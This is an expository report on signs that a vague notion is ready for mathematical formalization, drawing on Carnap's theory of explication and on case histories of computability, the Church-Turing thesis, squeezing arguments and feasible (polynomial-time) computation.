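# Signs that a vague scientific problem is ripe for formalization

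## What formalization is, and what could count as a sign that a problem is ready for it

Formalization means replacing a vague notion with an exact mathematical definition that people can use to prove results. Computation, probability and information have all been formalized, and nearly everyone who works on them today starts from the same definitions. Other notions, such as one particular event causing another, still have no agreed definition after decades of work. Historians can sort the successes from the failures afterwards, but it is harder to say whether anyone could have done so beforehand from what was visible in the field at the time.

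Warmth is a familiar example of formalization. Everyday speech sorts things into hot, warm and cold, and calls one thing "warmer than" another based on what the skin feels. Physicists use temperature, a number they read off a thermometer. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this his main example in 1950, when he described the general procedure in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech edition of that chapter, called the informal, felt notion the explicandum, the formal definition that scientists offer in its place the explicatum, and the replacement of one by the other explication.

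Explication is a wider term than formalization, because the new concept only has to be more exact than the old one. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition contains hardly any mathematics, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats it as a simple and largely unproblematic explication. Formalization is the mathematical kind of explication, where the new concept is exact enough to calculate and prove things with.

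A formal definition can also correct the notion it came from. Carnap imagined someone who enters a mildly heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer reads the same or a little lower. People trust the thermometer and say they were wrong to think the room was warmer, which means that "warmer" has come to mean "having a higher temperature".

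### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap's criteria for an explication are similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Pinder (2018) checks the temperature example against each in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*.

Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Temperature is similar enough to warmth because a thing that feels warmer than another usually has a higher temperature. Exactness requires explicit rules of use that tie the concept to a system of other exact concepts, as the rules for measuring temperature with a thermometer do. Carnap did not say precisely what he meant by exactness, but he was sympathetic to a comparative definition by the philosopher Arne Naess. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if its admissible interpretations are some, but not all, of the other's.

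A concept is fruitful if it helps people state many general truths, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical. Temperature, for example, appears in the ideal gas law and other laws. The measure is rough, since anyone can multiply general statements without limit by trivial rewording, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap never dealt with the problem of counting them. Carnap ranked simplicity last, using it only to decide between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

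The criteria can conflict, especially similarity and fruitfulness. Carnap gives the example of "fish", which in older usage meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists could have made that concept exact and kept whales and seals in it. They instead defined fish as cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, because animals that merely live in water have little else in common and a narrower class supports more general statements. The new concept was less similar to the old one but more useful for stating laws. Defining temperature also gave up some similarity, though less. Physicists could have ruled that two bodies have the same temperature whenever nobody feels a difference, which would have matched what people feel more closely but made both the measuring and the laws more awkward.

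How much similarity to give up depends on what the definition is for. Pinder adopts Jonah Schupbach's distinction between two aims. Someone who wants a better concept for science puts fruitfulness first and keeps as much similarity as that allows. Someone who wants to understand the concept people already have gives priority to similarity instead. P. F. Strawson's 1963 objection starts from the second aim. The same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, and a philosopher may wonder whether it is therefore really neither. A thermometer reading doesn't answer that question, and Strawson wrote that to offer exact scientific concepts to someone puzzled by it is to "change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the imprecision of ordinary language and dissolve once people use a more precise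 one. Pinder thinks the usual replies to Strawson miss part of his point, which was that a philosopher must also explain why the puzzle seemed compelling.

A definition can succeed completely in science and still leave part of the original notion untouched, so a study of successful formalizations has to judge success relative to some purpose. Carnap went further and held that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is correct, because the notion it replaces was never exact enough to settle the matter. In his view, we can only ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it does better than its competitors. The remaining observable signs of success are that most people in the field adopt the definition and then use it to prove or discover things.

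Both halves of that test are needed, because exactness alone is easy to achieve. Carnap mentions quantities that psychologists defined through exactly described tests but later dropped because they did not find the laws they had hoped for.

Carnap used the word "formalization" more narrowly than is usual now. For him it meant writing down axioms while leaving their basic terms without a meaning. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic take "0", "number" and "successor" as basic, and the ordinary theorems about whole numbers follow. But infinitely many collections of objects satisfy Peano's axioms, and nobody can learn from the axioms what it means to have five fingers on one hand. Gottlob Frege, and later Bertrand Russell, supplied this meaning by defining the number words in terms of logic. Carnap counted their definitions as an explication, but not Peano's axioms, and he complained that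 some authors thought they had explicated probability when they had only axiomatized it.

### The candidate signs

In this report, a problem is ripe if researchers could formalize it successfully with the knowledge and tools they had. A sign of ripeness is an observable feature of the field that is supposed to make successful formalization more likely soon. Five candidates come up repeatedly.

- *Multiple discovery*: two or more researchers arrive at the same definition independently, which the sociologist Robert Merton held to be the normal pattern in science.
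- *Enabling mathematics*: a mathematical theory becomes available without which nobody could have stated or used the definition.
- *Accumulated examples*: researchers have built up a stock of worked cases, awkward ones included, and mostly agree on the verdicts.
- *Convergence of rival accounts*: people who began with different informal descriptions of the notion find that they are describing the same thing.
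- *Practical demand*: somebody cannot get on with their work until the notion is sharper.

Each has some merit, but Carnap's own examples show some of the difficulties. One difficulty concerns the need for tools. The definition of temperature began with mercury, which takes up more room after contact with a warmer body than after contact with a cooler one. Carnap supposed for the sake of argument that people could see the mercury expand or shrink but could not measure by how much. They could then have defined "warmer" exactly, but they would have had no basis for a number. A missing instrument, or a missing piece of mathematics, can therefore limit how exact a definition gets without blocking every definition.

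Examples matter because they show which meaning is to be formalized. Carnap wanted the informal notion clarified before anyone tried to define it. A person might explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the chemist's wider class, or that they mean "true" as in "true statement" and not as in "true friend". He thought philosophers very often skipped this step and tried to answer questions like "What is causality?" or "What is life?" straight away. Yet people can have many clear examples of a notion for a very long time before anyone formalizes it. Every child could apply the number words correctly, and people had calculated by systematic rules for thousands of years before Frege explicated the concept of number. Carnap found it surprising that the explication was so difficult and came so late.

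One possible sign that a problem is ready for formalization is that people need a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a notion needs explication only when it is too unclear for the purpose at hand. The vagueness of "planet" did no harm until astronomers found Eris, which is more massive than Pluto and has a broadly similar kind of orbit, and had no rule for deciding whether it was the tenth planet. That need explains why they settled on a definition when they did, but not why a good one was within reach, since people have wanted definitions of many things that nobody knew how to define.

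Agreement between independent researchers looks like the most persuasive of the five signs, largely because of the example of computability, meaning what a person or machine can work out by following fixed rules. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) call computability a rare and unusually successful explication, and they say it is convincing partly because several independent models of computation converged. They are less confident about feasible computation, meaning what someone can compute with reasonable time and other resources. What counts as feasible varies from one branch of computer science to another.

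### Marks of success that come too late

Some of the best evidence for a formal definition is no help in predicting one, because it consists of theorems about the definition itself.

An equivalence result proves that two differently worded definitions pick out the same things. A uniqueness theorem proves that only one object meets a list of requirements, perhaps apart from differences in labelling or units, such as metres and feet. An invariance result proves that a definition does not depend, or hardly depends, on an arbitrary choice made in stating it. Ladha and colleagues give an example from feasible computation. The class of problems that an idealized machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, stays the same under many changes to the machine's design. Squeezing arguments also belong in this group.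 They place an informal notion between two formal definitions and show that the two definitions are equivalent.

All of these require a written definition, so nobody can prove such a theorem until somebody has proposed a formalization. The theorem is then a good reason to accept that formalization, but it comes too late to help predict one.

Multiple discovery is close to this group. If two people have reached the same definition, the definition already exists, and if they worded it differently, it may take a proof to show that the two versions are equivalent. Several groups working on the problem at once, or informal accounts becoming more alike, might be visible sooner, but these are weaker signs. Anyone who cites multiple discovery as a sign should say which of these they mean.

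### What makes a sign usable

Whether a sign is worth watching for depends on its lead time and how often it misleads. Lead time is how long before the accepted formalization somebody could have seen the sign. A false positive is a case in which the sign was present but no accepted formalization followed. A sign is useful only if it is more common in cases where an accepted formalization followed than in cases where none did.

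Suppose that 20 out of 100 vague problems will reach an accepted formalization within some fixed period, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Formalized | Not formalized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Sign absent | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before looking for the sign, an observer should give a problem a 20% chance of success. Of the 48 problems that show the sign, 16 succeed, so the chance rises to 33%. The sign is twice as common among successes as among failures, so it doubles the odds of success from 1:4 to 1:2. A problem with the sign is still twice as likely to fail as to succeed. The sign's absence is stronger evidence in this example, since only 4 of the 52 problems without it succeed, about 8%.

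If 20% of attempts to formalize a problem succeed, and a sign appears in 80% of the successes, the sign's usefulness depends on how often it also appears in failures. If it appears in 80% of failures, an attempt with the sign still has a 20% chance of success, so the sign doesn't help predict the outcome. If it appears in only 10% of failures, the chance rises to 67%. A historian who studied only successes would find the sign in 80% of them in both cases, and could not tell whether it was useful.

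A sign can also lose all its predictive value by appearing too late. If, in 8 of the 16 successful cases that had the sign, it became visible only when the definition itself appeared, an observer judging earlier would see it in 8 future successes and 32 future failures. The success rate among problems showing the sign would then be 8 out of 40, or 20% again. In hindsight the sign would still look good, because it was present in 80% of the successes.

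In any real list of cases, some signs may cause others. Urgent demand draws more people to a problem, which makes it more likely that two of them will arrive at the same definition. Two independent signs of the strength in the table would raise the chance from 20% to 50%, but if one merely follows from the other, seeing both is no stronger evidence than seeing one. A problem counted as a failure may also be formalized later. A survey made in 1850 would have counted arithmetic as a false positive for accumulated examples, because Frege's work was still a few decades away.

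A fair test therefore has to include notions that were not formalized successfully. The seven cases used here, from the history of mathematics, science and philosophy, vary in how well formalization went. Computability, probability and information ended with definitions that nearly everyone in their fields uses. Feasible computation, randomness, and polyhedron and dimension (treated as one case) are partial successes. Their definitions are very useful but leave something disputed or fail to capture part of the notion. Actual causation, the question of whether one particular event caused another, remains unsettled despite many examples and proposals. We can then look for the same signs in three open problems from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

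Cases chosen because they are well documented are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate percentages like those in the table. But a single unsettled notion can still count somewhat against a sign. If actual causation had the examples, the mathematics and the demand, and still has no settled definition, then those three together do not guarantee one, however often they appear in successful cases.

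## Computability, 1928 to 1937: several definitions that picked out one class

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published a logic textbook containing what they called the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a method that would take any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some") and determine, in a finite number of steps, whether it can be proved from the axioms. This is the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. Eight years later Alonzo Church in Princeton and Alan Turing in Cambridge independently proved that no such method exists, which first required them to define exactly what a method is.

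The informal notion was an effective, or mechanical, method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, give the result after finitely many steps, and be something a person could carry out with only paper and pencil. The fourth condition, which is the vague one, is that carrying it out takes no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four.

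Logicians could show that a problem was solvable by a mechanical method without defining "mechanical method" precisely. To test a formula built only from "and", "or" and "not", for example, a person can try every combination of true and false for its parts, and anyone who sees this test can tell that it is mechanical. By 1930 logicians had found methods for several other restricted kinds of formula, and each time they only had to display the method. They needed a more precise definition to prove that a problem was unsolvable, because such a proof must cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. John von Neumann doubted in 1927 that the decision problem was solvable, and G. H. Hardy told an audience soon afterwards that a solution was "not to be expected". But *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* (Soare, 2008) reports that von Neumann had no idea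 how to prove the problem unsolvable.

Mathematicians already had an exact definition of one class of calculable functions, the primitive recursive functions. Roughly, a function is primitive recursive if it can be built up from very simple functions by rules that give the value at *n* + 1 from the value at *n*. Addition, multiplication and powers are all primitive recursive. In 1928, however, Ackermann published a proof that a function using recursion on two variables at once is not primitive recursive. Anyone can calculate its values by rote, so the class was too narrow to include every calculable function.

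### Post's unpublished definition

The American logician Emil Post had reached a wide enough definition in 1921. Urquhart (2008), in *Emil Post*, describes him as largely independent of Hilbert's school. Post started from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic, and treated its formulas as strings of meaningless marks. During a fellowship year at Princeton in 1920–21, he hoped to find a single decision method for all of mathematics by reducing its formal systems to simpler ones.

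Post could not solve some of the simple systems. In one of them, a person looks at the first symbol of a string of 0s and 1s, adds 00 to the end if it is 0 or 1101 if it is 1, deletes the first three symbols, and repeats. Post could not find a general way to predict what would happen to a given starting string, and the problem was still open when De Mol described it in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens* (2013).

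Post then proved that a simple kind of system, which he called normal, could replace much more elaborate ones. A normal system has one starting string and a finite list of rules, each of which removes a specific group of symbols from the front of a string and adds another group to the end. He concluded that if any process can generate a set of strings, some normal system can too. He also argued that no method could decide, for every normal system, which strings it generates.

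Post published none of this at the time. His confidence came from months of working with these systems, and De Mol reports that he knew this would not convince people without that experience. He thought the claim needed a complete analysis of the ways the human mind can set up finite processes. Manic-depressive illness and heavy teaching then took up much of the next fifteen years. He submitted a full account about twenty years after the work, but Hermann Weyl rejected it. It came out only in 1965, after Post's death.

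### Lambda-definability and general recursiveness

The next definition came from a notation Church used to distinguish a function from its values. He wrote λx[x² + 1] for the function that takes any number x to x² + 1. Applying it to 3 means substituting 3 for x. Church's system also contained axioms for logic, but the part that matters here has only variables, the λ sign, and the application of one expression to another.

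Numbers are also functions in this language. The number 2 is λfx.f(f(x)), which means "apply f twice to x", and 3 applies f three times. The successor function, which adds one, is λnfx.f(n(f, x)), or "apply f to x *n* times, and then once more". Substituting 2 for *n* and simplifying gives λfx.f(f(f(x))), which is 3. A function is lambda-definable if some expression yields its values in this way, by substitution alone.

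Church's student Stephen Kleene tested which calculable functions had lambda-definitions. Kleene (1981) recalled in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that the first real obstacle was the predecessor function, which subtracts one. Church had almost convinced himself that it had no lambda-definition when Kleene found one in a dentist's office early in 1932. Kleene's method starts with the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly drops the first number, shifts the others left and adds a new last number one larger than the old one. This gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on, and the first entries 1, 1, 2 are the predecessors of 1, 2 and 3 (with 1 counting as its own predecessor). Church and Kleene went on thinking of calculable functions, and Kleene kept finding lambda-definitions for them.

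By about March 1934 Church was proposing that the lambda-definable functions are all the effectively calculable ones. Kleene tried to refute this by diagonalization. He imagined a list of the lambda-definable functions and defined a new function whose value at *n* is one more than the value of the *n*th function at *n*. The new function differs from every function on the list, so if people could calculate it, Church was wrong. But some lambda expressions never yield a value for some inputs, and there is no effective way of excluding them, so a person calculating the new function could get stuck forever. Kleene became a supporter of the proposal overnight. The same argument does show that some effectively calculable functions are not primitive recursive, because every primitive recursive function yields a value for every input.

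Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems of 1931 had made him the leading logician of the time, was also at Princeton. He called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935. Church replied that he would try to prove that lambda-definability covered any definition Gödel could offer that seemed even partly satisfactory.

Gödel presented a definition in lectures that spring, adapting a suggestion that the French logician Jacques Herbrand had sent him in 1931. A function is general recursive if a person can deduce exactly one value for every input from a finite set of equations, using only two rules, which are putting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. Given addition, for example, the equations d(0) = 0 and d(n + 1) = d(n) + 2 define doubling, because the rules give d(1) = 2, then d(2) = 4, and so on. The equations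 need not follow the pattern of primitive recursion, so the definition includes Ackermann's function. Gödel did not claim that the definition was complete, and he later wrote that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that it covered every possible recursion.

Church and Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same. Church announced his claim publicly in April 1935, now in terms of recursive functions, and he and Kleene published their proofs in 1936, but Gödel was still not persuaded of the claim.

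### Turing's machine

Turing (1936) began *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by comparing a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations, to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, now usually called states. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, which scans one square at a time. The machine's state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state.

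The following machine adds one to a number in binary notation. It starts in the state "seek" on the leftmost digit.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 or 1 | move right | seek |
| seek | blank | move left | carry |
| carry | 1 | write 0, move left | carry |
| carry | 0 or blank | write 1 | stop |

Suppose the tape reads 1011, which is eleven in binary. The machine moves right past the last digit, then steps back onto it and begins to carry. It changes the last 1 to 0, does the same to the 1 before it, then changes the 0 before that to 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. Turing's own machines mostly printed endless sequences of digits, such as the binary expansion of a number, but they worked from tables of this kind.

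Each table is a finite list of symbols, so Turing could code it as a whole number and put all the machines in order. He described a universal machine that can imitate any other machine from its code. He also showed that no machine can determine, from the code of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will print digits forever. If such a tester existed, another machine, H, could use it to pick out all the machines that print forever, then print the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. H would itself print forever, so it would eventually reach its own code, say in hundredth place. To find its hundredth digit, H would have to work out the first hundred digits that it prints, including the hundredth. It would never get past that point, which contradicts the conclusion that it prints forever.

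A machine that decided every formula of first-order logic would make such a tester possible, so no such machine exists. This is a negative answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question only if Turing machines can carry out every effective method, a claim now known as the Church-Turing thesis. Church made the corresponding claim for recursive or lambda-definable functions.

### Why Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel

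Turing argued for the claim by asking what a person does when calculating on paper, and what limits apply to anyone doing it. The paper can be treated as a tape divided into squares. The number of different symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. There is also a limit to how many squares a person can take in at a glance. For example, a person has to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 digit by digit to tell whether they are the same number. When the person looks somewhere else, the new squares must lie within some fixed distance of the old ones.

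The person's next step depends on the symbols in view and on their state of mind. Turing assumed that the number of relevant states is finite, for the same reason that the number of symbols is. He broke the work into steps so simple that each changes at most one symbol. A machine with one internal state for each state of mind can carry out every such step. This machine may need to scan several squares at once, but an ordinary one-square machine can simulate it in more steps.

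Turing had another version for readers who disliked the talk of states of mind. In it, the person stops after every step, leaves a note explaining how to continue, then goes away and forgets everything. The note and the symbols on the tape determine the next step, including what the person writes in the next note.

Turing admitted that all such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but his starts from the informal notion and works towards a formal definition. The agreement between Church's and Gödel's definitions did not connect either one to the informal notion, since equivalent definitions can both be wrong. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error common to all the definitions. Church had also offered a more direct argument, based on calculating a function's values one by one inside a system of logic, but it assumed that each step of the logic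 is a recursive operation, which was close to what he needed to show.

Gödel wrote in 1968 that he had been "completely convinced only by Turing's paper". Kleene wrote that Gödel apparently accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared, while Soare says he accepted Turing's thesis at once but never accepted Church's. They disagree mostly about Gödel's reasons. Once Turing had proved that his machines compute exactly the lambda-definable functions, anyone who accepted his claim had to accept that Church had picked out the right functions of whole numbers, whatever they thought of Church's argument.

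Turing's analysis has weak points as well. His student Robin Gandy thought he had dismissed two-dimensional paper much too briefly. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Turing's argument among the strongest reasons for accepting the thesis. Later attempts to prove the thesis from axioms have had to assume that the axioms describe calculation correctly.

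### Post's boxes, and a hypothesis about people

Post's *Finite Combinatory Processes* (1936) gave a definition very close to Turing's. A worker moves along an endless row of boxes, each either empty or marked with a stroke. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the current box is marked. The worker follows a numbered list of instructions, which specify what to do, which instruction to follow next, and when to stop. If *n* marked boxes to the right of the starting point represent the number *n*, the worker can add one by moving right to the first empty box, marking it and stopping.

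Post had read Church's paper and disliked that it presented the proposal as a definition, which is a decision about how to use a word. He thought the claim that no effective method goes beyond the recursive functions was about the limits of human beings and could turn out to be false. He called it a "working hypothesis" in need of "continual verification". He planned to devise wider and wider descriptions of what a worker might do and to show that each reduces to the boxes. If that kept succeeding, he would regard the hypothesis as a natural law. He also thought the equivalence proofs had already made Church's claim much more than a hypothesis. In a 1937 letter to Church, quoted by De Mol, he offered odds of 1000 to 1 that it was true, but would not stake his soul on it.

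This conflicts with Carnap's view that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is correct. Post thought one could ask, and Gödel later said that Turing's definition was both correct and unique. Their view is easier to hold here than for "fish" or "planet", because a single calculable function that no Turing machine computes would refute the thesis. Ackermann's function had refuted the identification of calculability with primitive recursion in the same way.

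### How independent the definitions were

Two of the definitions, lambda-definability and general recursiveness, came from one small group in Princeton. Kleene was Church's student, and both attended Gödel's lectures in the spring of 1934, after Gödel arrived in the autumn of 1933. Gödel presented general recursiveness soon after rejecting lambda-definability, so the two proposals were not made independently. The mathematics was more independent, since lambda-definability grew out of a notation for functions and general recursiveness out of a long tradition of defining functions by recursion, and neither was designed to match the other.

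Turing worked in Cambridge, where he had heard about the decision problem in 1935 in lectures by Max Newman. Newman recalled describing a constructive process as purely mechanical and perhaps saying that a machine could do it. Turing learned of the Princeton definitions only when his paper was ready to send off. He then added an outline of a proof that his definition was equivalent to Church's, and published the detailed proof in 1937. The London Mathematical Society hesitated to publish his paper because Church had published first, until Newman persuaded it that Turing's approach was different enough. Because Turing reached his definition independently, it is better evidence of multiple discovery than either of the Princeton ones, although everyone involved shared Hilbert's problem and Gödel's 1931 paper as background.

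Post wrote his 1936 paper entirely independently of Turing's, according to an editor's note printed with it, but he knew Church's work and was reacting to it. Soare objects to calling Post's contribution essentially the same as Turing's. Post had no universal machine, did not prove that his definition was equivalent to any other, and gave no analysis of why every calculable function should fall under it. Nor did he prove the decision problem unsolvable, since he believed that Church had already done so. These are good reasons to give Turing more credit, but they still reached very similar definitions separately, so this counts as a multiple discovery. Post's strongest claim to independence is his work of 1921, which owed nothing to Gödel, Church or Turing and was unknown to all of them.

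### What an observer could have seen

In 1930 there was obvious practical demand, but mostly for a decision method. Only the minority who expected that no such method existed had reason to want a definition. There were plenty of examples, going back to Euclid, and Ackermann's function was a recent and useful awkward case. Informal accounts were already close to one another. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group, had spoken in 1921 of purely mechanical calculation that a machine might one day carry out, and Hardy spoke of a finite system of rules. No multiple discovery was visible. It would have been hard to name any missing mathematics, since Post had managed with what was available in 1921. Gödel's technique of coding formulas as numbers, published in 1931, helped later researchers prove things about their definitions, but they did not need it to state them.

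By the end of 1934, an observer in Princeton could have seen two formal definitions and a growing list of functions that fitted the first. An observer elsewhere would have seen less, and Kleene remembered that audiences in those years received lambda-definability coldly. Gödel had suggested to Church that they might state the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and work from there, which shows that he thought the informal notion still needed attention.

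In early 1936, before Turing showed Newman his paper that April, the two Princeton definitions were known to be equivalent. Church also needed the thesis to be true, because his negative answer to the decision problem depended on it. An observer who relied on agreement between definitions would have considered the matter settled, and would have been right about which functions are computable. Gödel knew about the same agreement but still thought the case incomplete. Turing's independent version became known only with the paper that completed the case, so it gave no advance sign that the problem was ripe.

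## Feasible computation: how a formal definition is tested against the informal notion

The definitions of computability are equivalent, but they could still all miss the informal notion in the same way. Kreisel raised this worry and also found a kind of argument that can sometimes remove it, which philosophers now call a squeezing argument. His example was logical validity. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, identify the argument's best-known source as a 1967 paper, which grew out of a 1965 lecture in London.

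### Squeezing logical validity

The argument "Some birds swim, and some birds fly, so some birds both swim and fly" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are true. "Some numbers are even, and some numbers are odd, so some numbers are both even and odd" has the same form, but its premises are true and its conclusion is false. An argument is valid in virtue of its form if its premises are never true and its conclusion false, whatever things we choose to talk about and whatever meanings we give to words like "bird" and "swim". Logicians call each such choice a structure.

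The usual formal definition of validity considers only structures whose objects form a set. But some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. If an argument had no counterexample among these structures but failed for some larger collection, the formal definition would count an invalid argument as valid. Kreisel showed that this never happens in first-order logic.

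1. If the standard rules of proof lead from the premises to the conclusion, the argument is valid. Each rule leads only from truths to truths in any structure, however large, so a chain of them does too.
2. If the argument is valid, it has no set-sized counterexample, because it has no counterexample of any size.
3. If it has no set-sized counterexample, the rules of proof lead from the premises to the conclusion. This is Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929.

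The steps form a circle of implications, so the provable arguments, the valid arguments and the arguments without a set-sized counterexample are all the same. Steps 1 and 2 connect the informal notion to formal ones, and they are hard to dispute because each is a weak claim. Step 3 relates two exact concepts, so mathematicians can prove it.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, makes step 2 even safer by considering only counterexamples about whole numbers, since the usual proof of the completeness theorem needs no others. He also uses the word "tall" to show why the theorem is essential. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, but these uncontroversial bounds leave "tall" as vague as before because many men are between the two heights.

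A squeezing argument also needs a fairly definite informal notion. The argument "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O molecules" arguably cannot have a true premise and a false conclusion, but it is unclear whether it is logically valid. People also disagree about whether a contradiction entails every statement, even unrelated ones. Smith argues that the everyday idea of validity does not settle such cases. Logicians settle them by choosing to talk about validity in virtue of form and explaining it in terms of structures. The squeezing argument works only after this step, and it shows that this informal explanation already fixes exactly which arguments are valid.

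*Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* concludes that squeezing arguments fail to single out one informal notion of validity. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise a related difficulty, which is that when logicians have rival accounts of what a structure is, they need a standard for choosing between them before they can make a squeezing argument.

Kreisel was more optimistic about informal notions than Carnap. Dean and Kurokawa report that he thought a traditional notion can look endlessly ambiguous at first, but that in many cases a few basic distinctions are enough to get decisive results. He even spoke of "philosophical proof". Smith's account partly agrees with both. People have some freedom in how they sharpen a vague notion, but once they have done so, they may no longer be free to choose the formal definition.

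### Attempts to prove the Church-Turing thesis

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) tries the same method on computability. One bound is easy to establish: every function that a Turing machine computes is computable in the informal sense, because anyone can follow the machine's table by rote. The other bound has to be a formal condition loose enough that every mechanical method necessarily meets it.

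Smith takes this condition from Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii's work in the 1950s. Their algorithms work on a network of cells joined by arrows, rather than on a tape. At each step, the algorithm replaces one patch of the network with another, which can change the arrows as well as the symbols, and then moves to a nearby patch. Each algorithm must have fixed limits on the number of symbols, the number of arrows leaving a cell, the size of a patch and the distance moved. These limits can be any size, and Smith allows patches as large as a galaxy. Many of these procedures are far beyond any human calculator, but that is acceptable because this bound only has to leave nothing out.

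Even these algorithms compute only recursive functions, and this theorem closes the gap. The proof codes each state of the network as a number. A primitive recursive function then gives the code of the state after any number of steps, and a search finds the step at which the algorithm halts.

To resist this argument, someone would have to describe a mechanical method that breaks one of the limits. Gödel's objection that a mind's distinguishable states might grow without end does not provide such a method, because Smith sharpens the informal notion partly by counting only methods that an agent of fixed ability can follow.

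Gödel had suggested another route to Church, which was to start from axioms about calculability. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a proof of this kind in 2008, using three of Gurevich's axioms. Under these axioms, an algorithm moves from state to state by a fixed rule. Each state is a mathematical structure, and the rule depends only on how the structure is arranged, not on what its objects are. Only a bounded part of the state affects any one step.

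These axioms alone would allow an algorithm to start with an uncomputable function built into it, so Dershowitz and Gurevich also required the starting data to be recursive. In *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, Boker and Dershowitz (2022) acknowledge some circularity in this requirement. They prefer an axiom they proposed in 2005, which allows only finite data at the start, apart from what is needed to represent the objects of the calculation. Critics object that such proofs only replace the original question with whether every effective method satisfies the axioms.

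Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that a computation is a special kind of mathematical argument, in which the result follows from the instructions and the input. He assumed that first-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument. Given that assumption, the completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of the result, and a Turing machine can find the proof by searching. The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that this is circular. Someone who doubts the Church-Turing thesis can also suppose a stronger logic, whose proofs only a machine more powerful than a Turing machine can check.

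Church and Kleene both held that nobody could prove the Church-Turing thesis, because one side of it is informal. Smith replies that mathematicians already accept as a theorem that some computable functions are not primitive recursive, even though "computable" is informal there too. The comparison helps his case, but that theorem needs only one clear example of a computable function. The disputed half of the thesis covers every possible method, and Boker and Dershowitz agree that this is much harder to establish.

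### Polynomial time

Everyone in this debate ignores how long a calculation takes. Taking time into account gives a different notion, feasible computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of testing whether two numbers have a common factor. Euclid's algorithm does this in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller number. For some other problems, every known method searches through a number of cases that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A Turing machine can solve both kinds of problem, but only the first kind is practical for large inputs.

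A method runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed numbers *c* and *k*, it takes at most *c* × *n*ᵏ steps on every input of length *n*. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a Turing machine can answer in polynomial time. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes an input of length 100 in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same input.

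Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed polynomial time as a standard for feasible computation in 1965. Cobham was studying the difficulty of computing functions. Ladha and colleagues recount that he noticed that basic operations such as addition and multiplication have polynomial-time methods, and that changing the type of Turing machine does not change which functions can be computed in polynomial time.

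Edmonds had a method for a matching problem. Given a group of people, some of whom can work together, the task is to form as many working pairs as possible without using anyone twice. Trying every combination also solves this problem, so he needed to explain why his method was worth having. In a section titled "digression", he defined an efficient algorithm as one whose difficulty grows only algebraically with the size of the input. With 20 people and 100 possible pairs, trying every combination requires about 10³⁰ checks, while Edmonds's method takes about 40,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

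The claim that feasible computation is polynomial-time computation is now called the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, but neither Cobham nor Edmonds asserted that the two must be the same. Both found it hard to say what counts as a single step, and both noted the resemblance to the Church-Turing thesis.

One argument for polynomial time is that people expect feasible methods to remain feasible when combined. If one method takes *n*² steps and produces up to *n*² symbols, running a second quadratic method on that output can take *n*⁴ steps, so quadratic time is not closed under composition (using one method's output as another's input). Polynomial time is closed under composition because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. The polynomial-time functions are the smallest class that contains every function computable in quadratic time and is closed under the ordinary ways of combining methods.

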